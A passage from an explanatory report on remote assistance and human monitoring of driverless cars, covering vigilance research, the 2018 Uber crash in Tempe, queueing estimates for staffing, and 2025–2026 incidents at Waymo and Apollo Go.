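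The delay that matters for advice is the age of the assistant's view of the scene when the car acts on it. That age includes the signal's travel time in both directions, the assistant's thinking time, and any time the car spends waiting for a gap. Moving an assistant from the Philippines to the United States would save about 0.2 seconds on the round trip, or 4% of a five-second exchange. May Mobility addresses the age of advice more directly by blocking expired commands, but it has not said how soon a command expires.

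Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous. The office asked whether outdated information contributed to the remote assistant's mistake about the stopped school bus, but offered no evidence that it did.

### Understanding a scene from nothing

To give good advice, a remote assistant needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Someone in the car builds this up continuously, and may remember a child who has just disappeared behind a parked van or a driver who has been changing lanes erratically for the past minute. A remote assistant connects only when the car asks for help, so they have to start from nothing each time.

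Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, reviews what a video link loses besides the feel of the car's movement. A flat picture gives fewer clues to depth. Sound, if there is any, is lower quality and has to be heard over office noise. Ship's crews often switch off the autopilot in rough seas to feel how the ship is moving, but a remote operator cannot feel the vehicle move. Some remote drivers have described the work as driving "deaf" or said it feels like a game.

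Companies can give remote staff some of the information they would otherwise miss. Vay's drivers hear traffic through microphones on the outside of the car, and Zoox's staff can hear the audio that the ADS receives, which could help them notice a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Waymo's agents can rewind the video to see some of what happened before the request. Remote staff may also see things that a driver in the car would miss, because the car's cameras and other sensors face in every direction.

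More information does not always help. In one of Mutzenich's experiments, people who watched driving videos understood the scene less well when they also had a rear-view picture. In another, participants made faster and more accurate decisions about 360-degree videos with a headset than with an ordinary screen, though headsets can cause motion sickness. Mutzenich also recounts how an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition turned the robot's camera to look at something, forgot to turn it back, and drove the robot into the crowd.

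Darkness and rain make the task harder. Neumeier showed people clips of real driving at five levels of video quality and asked whether they could drive remotely at each level. For eight of the ten scenes, the 70 people whose answers he analysed considered at least one level good enough. For the other two, a suburban street on a rainy night and a wet highway at dawn or dusk, they rejected even the best. They were judging clips on their own screens, not driving, but remote staff who have to tell a puddle from a hole in the road would face the same difficulty.

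Estimates of how long it takes to understand a remote scene vary widely. Mutzenich cites an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the positions of the cars on a three-lane road, and at least 20 seconds to judge their relative speeds. In Scholtz and colleagues' 2004 field trials of semi-autonomous off-road vehicles, operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds on average when the request for help gave no reason.

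These times are much longer than Waymo's "matter of seconds", but the tasks differ. An assistant who only has to say which lane the cones close does not need to know the speed of every car nearby. The off-road trials suggest that a specific question saves a lot of time, and Waymo's cars typically send one. But a narrow question, such as one about cones, may draw the assistant's attention away from something more important elsewhere in the picture. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Quick answers help waiting passengers, but timing staff also gives them a reason to answer before they have looked around.

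A remote monitor who watched the car for its whole trip would already know what had happened before the problem arose, but only if they were still paying attention. Paying attention gets harder the longer a person watches a car that rarely needs help.

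## Why people miss rare failures when they watch a machine

If a robotaxi company gave every car its own watcher with a camera feed and a brake button, as many people imagine, the watcher might catch errors that the ADS misses. But they would spend nearly all their time watching a car drive correctly, and people are bad at noticing a rare fault in something that almost always works.

### Bainbridge's argument

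In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial and report the occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps as time went on, a decline in detection that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

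Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The remaining work is usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants.

Taking over is harder because skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task demands more skill than usual. In plants that people ran by hand, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act within seconds has no time to do that.

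A company installs automation because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check it. The computer decides faster and uses more information, so the watcher cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Someone watching a driverless car approach a cyclist would face this difficulty. The software may already have planned to slow down, so braking at once may be unnecessary, but waiting to find out uses up the time needed to stop.

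The vigilance decrement comes from time spent on the task. A related problem, automation complacency, occurs when people monitor a machine less closely because it has rarely failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, as well as research showing that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails. A software update that makes a car safer may therefore make the person watching it worse at catching the remaining errors.

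### Experiments with drivers and remote monitors

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement also appears when people monitor an automated car. Twenty-two young adults sat in a driving simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself. Their task was to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously at a junction, a hazard the simulated automation could not detect.

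Greenlee told Inside Science (*Caution*, 2018) that participants detected about 80% of the hazards at the start of the drive and only 50% by the end. That is a fall of 30 percentage points, or more than a third of the original rate, although the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society described it as 30% fewer hazards in a press release, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Reactions also slowed, and participants found the monitoring difficult and stressful even though they had no driving to do.

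A follow-up by the same group found smaller losses, with accuracy falling by between 7 and 21 percent over 40 minutes, according to New Atlas. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) found that drivers' vigilance declined more when the car was automated than when they drove it themselves. This comparison matters because manual drivers get tired too, and a decline under automation would mean less if manual driving produced the same one.

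None of these results show how often people miss failures on real roads. Cabrall et al. (2016) found in a review that classic vigilance tasks have little in common with the tasks in driving experiments, and that simulator studies differ greatly from on-road ones. A simulator study also has to fit enough hazards into 40 minutes to measure detection, while someone watching a real car might wait months for one.

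Researchers have studied remote monitors less. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, asked 24 people to watch simulated cars driving around Coventry, in England, and to pass any car that needed help to a separate remote operator. Participants understood the scene best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the cars didn't need. Having too little to do seems to have harmed their judgement, which is evidence against the idea that one watcher per car must be safest.

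*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment, shows how much participants relied on the cars' messages. Each car's video came with text explaining any stop, a timer, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after the car had stood still for 10 seconds. Participants provided help 92% of the time when a car signalled for it, and held back 94% of the time when it didn't.

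When the researchers withheld the amber border, participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed them. The researchers had expected them to miss more of the cars in trouble. Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, and over half of their needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to action bias, a preference for acting over waiting.

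These results are weak evidence of how well people would do over a long shift. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, and each car had a situation meant to prompt intervention about once every 10 minutes, so a person watching five cars saw one every two minutes on average. The situations also involved stopped cars, so the trials didn't test whether people would notice that a moving car was about to hit someone.

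### A failure once in five years

Errors could be much rarer in a real watcher's job than in these experiments. Suppose a driverless car makes an error that needs immediate human intervention once in 10,000 hours of driving. A person who watches one car for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would face such an error once every five years.

If the same person watched 20 cars, such an error would occur about once every 62 shifts, or roughly every three months. The watcher would get more practice but could look closely at only one car at a time, and the error might last only a few seconds.

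Errors that one watcher would rarely see would still be common across a fleet. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would have between two and three such errors daily. If watchers caught half of them, as Greenlee's participants did by the end of their drive, they would miss at least one a day.

Managers would also struggle to tell good watchers from bad ones. Someone who paid no attention could go five years without missing anything that mattered, and their record would look the same as a conscientious colleague's. Observing the watchers as they work would reveal the difference, but Uber's test programme in Arizona rarely used the cameras it had for this purpose.

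### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental ADS. A 44-year-old safety driver sat alone at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

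The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The table combines the NTSB's timelines of what the ADS registered and where the safety driver was looking.

| Seconds before impact | What the ADS registered | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing yet | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
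| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or moving along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane; the ADS planned to steer round it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path; the ADS withheld braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
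| 0.2 | A collision still ahead; the ADS sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | The driver took over | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

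Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. After the pause, the ADS would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

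The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the ADS was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the factory system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

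All of this left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency. Uber expected her to step in only when a collision was imminent, which left her little time even if she was watching. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. A remote watcher would have lost an eighth to a quarter of that time to a round-trip delay of half a second, which is about what Waymo's figures imply for its Philippine staff.

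The driver was not watching. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap along the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

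About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds, so she could respond quickly to a sound. In the last six seconds, the ADS did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. It considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The evidence fits complacency better than a vigilance decrement, in which attention fades over time, because the show on her phone was already playing when she set out. She had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

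The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers poorly and lacking effective measures against complacency. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it went from two people per car to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used two. Uber gave the remaining driver a simpler tablet for logging events, but she now had to do the logging as well as the watching.

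Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It checked the cabin video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB also listed two contributing factors outside Uber: Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

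In 2019, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What helps a watcher

Passive watchers can still be useful, even though they miss some failures. One who catches half of a car's dangerous errors prevents many crashes, provided that needless interventions don't cause as many. In Tempe, other safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks while the ADS was driving. Uber's software handled such pedestrians poorly, yet the NTSB's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, going back to September 2016, includes none in which a test car hit a pedestrian. Safety drivers probably deserve some of the credit, though the list does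 not show how often they stepped in.

It does include one case in which a driver who took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle hit a parked car. That was almost certainly better than a head-on collision.

A company may treat the person watching as a reason to remove other safeguards. Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and restricted its own system's, relying on a person to brake instead. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the Volvo's braking, removed its own system's one-second pause, put a second person back in each car and limited tests to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time without a driver's help.

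Uber also limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two, and used a camera to track where they were looking. The camera system sounded a chime if they looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said that the second person and the camera "begin" to address the failures in supervision. That wording is fair, because a camera can detect that a driver is facing the road, but people can look straight at a hazard without taking it in. Similarly, Bainbridge observed that plant operators who had to keep a log could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

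The *Final Report* from SAFER, a Swedish traffic safety research centre, explored using systems that detect distracted or tired drivers to monitor remote operators. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) doubt that remote staff can simply replace people in the car, because latency and divided attention make the remote task different. Better attention monitoring would help with divided attention but not with latency.

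Operators also have to take over from the machine, and practice helps with that. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them time in a simulator. She warned against adding artificial failures to keep people alert, because operators who saw the computer fail more often would stop trusting it.

Bainbridge's main remedy for missed events was an automatic alarm. People respond well to alarms, as the three-second response in Tempe and the 92% response rate in Coventry suggest. Requests for remote assistance work on the same principle and, like any alarm, cover only the problems the machine detects. She also asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. A person who has heard no alarm for months is unlikely to check that it still works.

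### Monitors aboard at Tesla and Aurora

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Elon Musk announced rides without these monitors in January 2026, but removing them from the whole Austin fleet took much longer. In August, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) used data from a website that tracks the cars to report that the Austin service seemed to have stopped using monitors. Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reached the same tentative conclusion and called the process slow.

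Tesla's miles without monitors then rose quickly. In July, the company reported more than 380,000 of them with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September, the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Waymo's lead at 200 million miles.

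Tesla calls these miles "unsupervised", meaning that no monitor is in the car. They are better evidence about the ADS than the earlier miles, when monitors may have prevented some incidents by catching its errors. But a million miles is too few to judge the worst outcomes. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a car could be many times more dangerous and still cover a million miles without killing anyone. Tesla also decides which incidents count as "notable".

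Aurora began running trucks in Texas with nobody in the cab in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora called this person an observer and said the automated driving system was still responsible for all of the driving. It then planned to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer in 2026.

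An observer in the driver's seat looks like a safety driver from outside, but the company expects different things of them. A safety driver has to catch the ADS's errors and faces the same difficulties as Uber's driver did, while Aurora said its trucks could drive safely without the observer. Tesla's monitors were closer to safety drivers, but they could not steer from the passenger seat. All of these people watched only one vehicle each. Remote staff usually serve many, and how many they can serve well depends on how often the vehicles need them.

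## How many cars one person can cover

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That ratio alone is a poor guide to how long a car waits for help, which also depends on how often the cars request it and how long each answer takes.

The ratio also depends on which cars and which people one counts. Waymo's fleet drove a little over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour averaged over day and night. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) puts the average speed on San Francisco's main roads at about 14 mph. At that speed, about 1,700 of Waymo's cars were driving at any moment, or 24 for each assistant on duty. Keeping 70 desks staffed around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, or one employee for every ten cars in the fleet.

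Waymo's service grew from six US cities in February to 13 metropolitan areas by September, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, nearly as many as the 400,000 Waymo gave for all its cities in February. Waymo told Senator Markey that it expected requests per mile to keep falling and would adjust its staffing, so the ratio of cars to staff may have moved in either direction.

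None of the other six companies that answered Markey said how many remote staff it had on duty. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to a commentary on the website Human Progress. The commentary attributes the rule to concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, so the old ratio is not a reliable measure of how often the cars needed help.

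The same commentary argues that 70 people could not cover 3,000 cars unless the cars handled the vast majority of situations themselves. The ratio supports this, since 70 people each helping one car could attend to only about 4% of the cars on the road at once, too few to be secretly driving the fleet. But the ratio doesn't show how busy the assistants are. That depends on how often the cars request help, which no company disclosed to Markey.

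Goodall's estimates show that the number of remote operators a driverless fleet needs depends heavily on how often its cars ask for help. He assumed that the fleet covered all of Uber's 2018 mileage and that each request took five minutes. The fleet would need 208 full-time operators if each car asked once in 397 hours, and 47,840 if each car asked once an hour.

### Staffing as a queue

A remote assistance centre works much like a call centre. Requests arrive at irregular times, a free assistant takes each one, and when nobody is free the cars queue. Call centres often plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall applied to driverless cars.

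The formula needs two quantities:

- *m* is the number of assistants on duty.
- *a* is the load, which is the average number of requests per hour (λ) divided by the number one assistant can handle per hour (μ). The request rate λ is the number of cars on the road times the requests each makes per hour.

The load is the average number of assistants who would be busy if nobody ever had to queue. The probability *P* that a request has to wait is then

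*P* = *T* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᵐ⁻¹/(*m* − 1)! + *T*)

where

*T* = (*a*ᵐ/*m*!) × *m*/(*m* − *a*)

An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The terms before *T* in the brackets are the relative likelihoods that none, one, two and so on up to *m* − 1 assistants are busy. *T* is the relative likelihood that all of them are, and *P* is therefore the share of the time when a new request finds nobody free. The mean wait across all requests, including those that someone answers at once, is

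*W* = *P* ÷ (μ × (*m* − *a*))

Both formulas hold only when the load, *a*, is smaller than the number of staff, *m*. As *a* approaches *m*, the mean wait rises steeply.

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars on the road, each car makes one request an hour, which takes 30 seconds to handle. One assistant can handle 120 requests an hour, so the load is 3,000 ÷ 120 = 25, enough to keep 25 assistants constantly busy. The table shows what happens with different numbers of staff.

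| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 23 seconds |
| 27 | 60% | 9 seconds |
| 28 | 46% | 4.6 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 0.1 seconds |

With 30 assistants, three-quarters of the cars get someone at once, and the rest wait six seconds on average. If requests rise by 10%, more than half of the cars have to wait, and the mean wait goes up to 6.5 seconds. If requests rise by 20%, the load reaches 30, every assistant is always busy, and the queue grows for as long as the rise lasts.

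Seventy assistants could in principle handle fewer than 2.8 requests per car per hour with all 3,000 cars on the road. One assistant for every 43 cars is therefore more than enough for an ordinary day if each Waymo car requests help less than once an hour, as may be the case, but not enough if each requests it three times an hour.

At the same ratio and request rate, a large team can answer requests sooner than a small one. Suppose the company splits its 30 assistants into two separate teams of 15, each with half the cars. The ratio is still one to 100, but 40% of requests now have to wait and the mean wait triples to 4.8 seconds, because one team can have a queue while the other has people free. Waymo matches each request with someone certified for that task, which divides its pool in a similar way, though an assistant with several certifications can belong to more than one group. A small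 operator in one city would need more staff per car than Waymo to give the same service.

In very large pools, a small percentage increase in staff greatly improves reliability. Goodall modelled every car in the United States as driverless and found that cutting the tolerated failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion took only 6.3% more operators. But a large team planned this efficiently has proportionally less slack to absorb a surge in demand.

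The formula probably overstates waiting on a normal day at Waymo, since it assumes that every car stays in the queue until someone answers. Waymo says most of its cars resolve the question themselves and leave the queue before then. How long cars wait in bad conditions depends on whether they can still do that.

### When all the cars ask at once

Erlang's formula also assumes that requests are independent, meaning that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. The assumption is reasonable for a double-parked van, which might hold up one or two cars. It fails when something affects a whole city, such as a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update.

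Suppose all 3,000 cars ask for help once within the same ten minutes, making no more requests than they would in an ordinary hour in the example above. Seventy assistants who take 30 seconds each can answer 140 requests a minute, or 1,400 in the ten minutes. The other 1,600 cars are still waiting at the end, and the assistants need about 11 more minutes to reach them all, provided no car asks again. The company would need 150 assistants to keep pace with the surge.

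Goodall did consider emergencies. In one scenario, an attack on a city puts an extra million driverless cars on American roads at the busiest hour. During the night shift, 57% of requests have to wait and the mean wait is 8 seconds. During the day shift, which has more staff, 16% have to wait, and for less than a second on average. (Goodall describes these as the waits of queued cars only, but his formula averages over all requests.)

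These results are reassuring mainly because the scenario changes only the number of cars. It assumes that each car still requests help once every 397 hours, even as people flee a terrorist attack. In a real emergency, the number of cars may hardly change while each one requests help far more often.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services.

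Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and for a few hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back because its facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for help rose well above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for a reply. When replies slowed down, some cars stayed where they were and added to the congestion. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks "out of an abundance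 of caution during our early deployment", when the fleet was smaller.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops between noon and 11 p.m. in which a car stood still for at least two minutes and, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. According to the filing, 829 cars had entered the area, an average of nearly two stops per car, so some must have stopped more than once. Press and official accounts often give the number of stalled cars as more than 1,500, but that figure counts stops.

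After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had to move two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how many of the stops the backlog caused. Waymo says the total includes cars held up by traffic, erratic drivers and other ordinary obstructions, but it has not published a breakdown. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to the county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026).

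The published numbers do not fully explain the backlog either. Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds per request could clear 7,000 requests in 50 minutes, and the cars met those 7,000 dark signals over a whole day. Perhaps each check took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 assistants were available. Gridlock may also have caused many requests unrelated to dark signals.

Lost connections are another possibility. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks and described the cars as having lost contact with remote staff. Waymo's filing does not mention this, and the surge of requests at its centres means many cars still had a working link. The two problems could have occurred in different streets.

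According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street might mean freeing particular cars first. An assistant who takes the next request from a fleet-wide queue may not know which car is blocking the others.

Emergency services also had to wait. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, and the dispatch centre called that line 31 times, but Mayor Daniel Lurie reached company executives almost immediately. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's representative had earlier told the CPUC that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled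 robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). These accounts can both be true, since even a few stalled cars can seriously delay emergency crews.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him. Waymo had kept a confirmation rule from its early days as its fleet grew, and took nearly an hour to suspend service after the surge began. One of its managers said at the hearing that Waymo had not suspended service immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. But the confirmation rule was part of how the cars drove, so software and management are hard to separate here.

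### What Waymo changed

Most of Waymo's changes aim to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they need fewer confirmations at dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also sets off an internal alert so managers can act sooner. The company told the hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems.

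Having cars ask for help less often is a more dependable way to handle surges in requests than adding staff, because a surge can develop in minutes, faster than a company can call people in. It also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. Waymo's 7,000 such crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage this alone, although remote assistants confirmed an unknown share of them.

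Waymo also said it had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents, but it could not tell the city's supervisors how many people it had added. Its product manager Chinmay Jain said the company studied demand closely and could add assistants to match it. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The queueing arithmetic partly supports her view, since a surge can require more than twice as many staff as an ordinary evening.

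In May 2026, Waymo gave the CPUC more information on how it would protect riders during operational disruptions, according to the CPUC's August letter on the company's request to change its service (CPUC, 2026).

### Other mass stoppages in 2026

The most similar incident happened three months after the power cut, in the Chinese city of Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the road. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, and the police said that more than 100 had stopped. There were minor collisions but no injuries.

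Passengers had trouble reaching anyone. One told Chinese media that the car's screen showed a message saying staff would arrive within five minutes, AP reported. Nobody came, so he pressed the SOS button, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out by himself. Another passenger, surnamed Lu, was stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road with trucks passing on both sides. A video he provided showed his calls from the car's screen repeatedly cutting off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

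Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" before the investigation had finished. The trade site EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service mentioned network problems, but that is weak evidence of the cause. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune.

More remote assistants could have helped in San Francisco, where many of the cars were able to drive and needed only an answer. In Wuhan, the cars seem to have stopped because the system itself had failed, which advice about the road could not fix. More people answering the phones would still have helped Lu, and more staff on the streets might have reached him sooner.

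Waymo's largest interruptions in late 2026 were deliberate. In November, after California's ban, it suspended freeway driving, which affected five of its 13 service areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). On 18 November it halted its Bay Area service during heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). It had tracked the storm and taken some cars off the road beforehand, but one still blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another broke down elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Five days later, Waymo stopped rides before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

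Taking cars off the road reduces the load on remote staff before a surge starts. Zoox does this on a smaller scale. According to its letter to Markey, it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, brings in more people or moves work to another centre. Removing cars works best when there is some warning, as with a storm. An earthquake comes without warning, and every car already on the road may need help at once.

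## What happens when the remote person is wrong

All seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey assured him that the automated driving system would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, according to his office. Waymo wrote that it confirms in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. Tesla was less explicit and did not mention rejecting bad advice in its letter.

Such a check can catch an object in the path fairly easily, because the car's own sensors can detect it. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on a remote worker's wrong answer about something its software had been unable to determine.

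### The school bus in Austin

The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary and draws on video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms extended from the driver's side. The undivided street has two through lanes in each direction. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus signaling this way to stop and stay stopped.

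An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before the answer came. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

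Until the remote agent answered, the Waymo had behaved better than the four cars that drove past the bus. Shepardson, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that those cars prompted the Waymo to ask, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. It has not said why the agent answered "No" or what the video showed. The passing cars may have made it look as if the bus's signals were off, but that is a guess.

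Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither a missing licence nor a delay is likely to explain the mistake. The agent worked in Michigan, and the office's findings concern Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who need only a local licence. The agent also only had to report what was visible, which took no knowledge of Texas law. The bus still had its arms out when the Waymo passed, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. Overseas staffing may carry other risks, but moving every assistant to the United States would not have prevented this mistake.

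### Before and after the recall

The mistake came a month after Waymo recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses. NHTSA had begun investigating in October 2025 because of a case in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm.

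Austin's school district then documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The district asked Waymo to suspend driving while children were traveling to and from school. In an NHTSA email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request.

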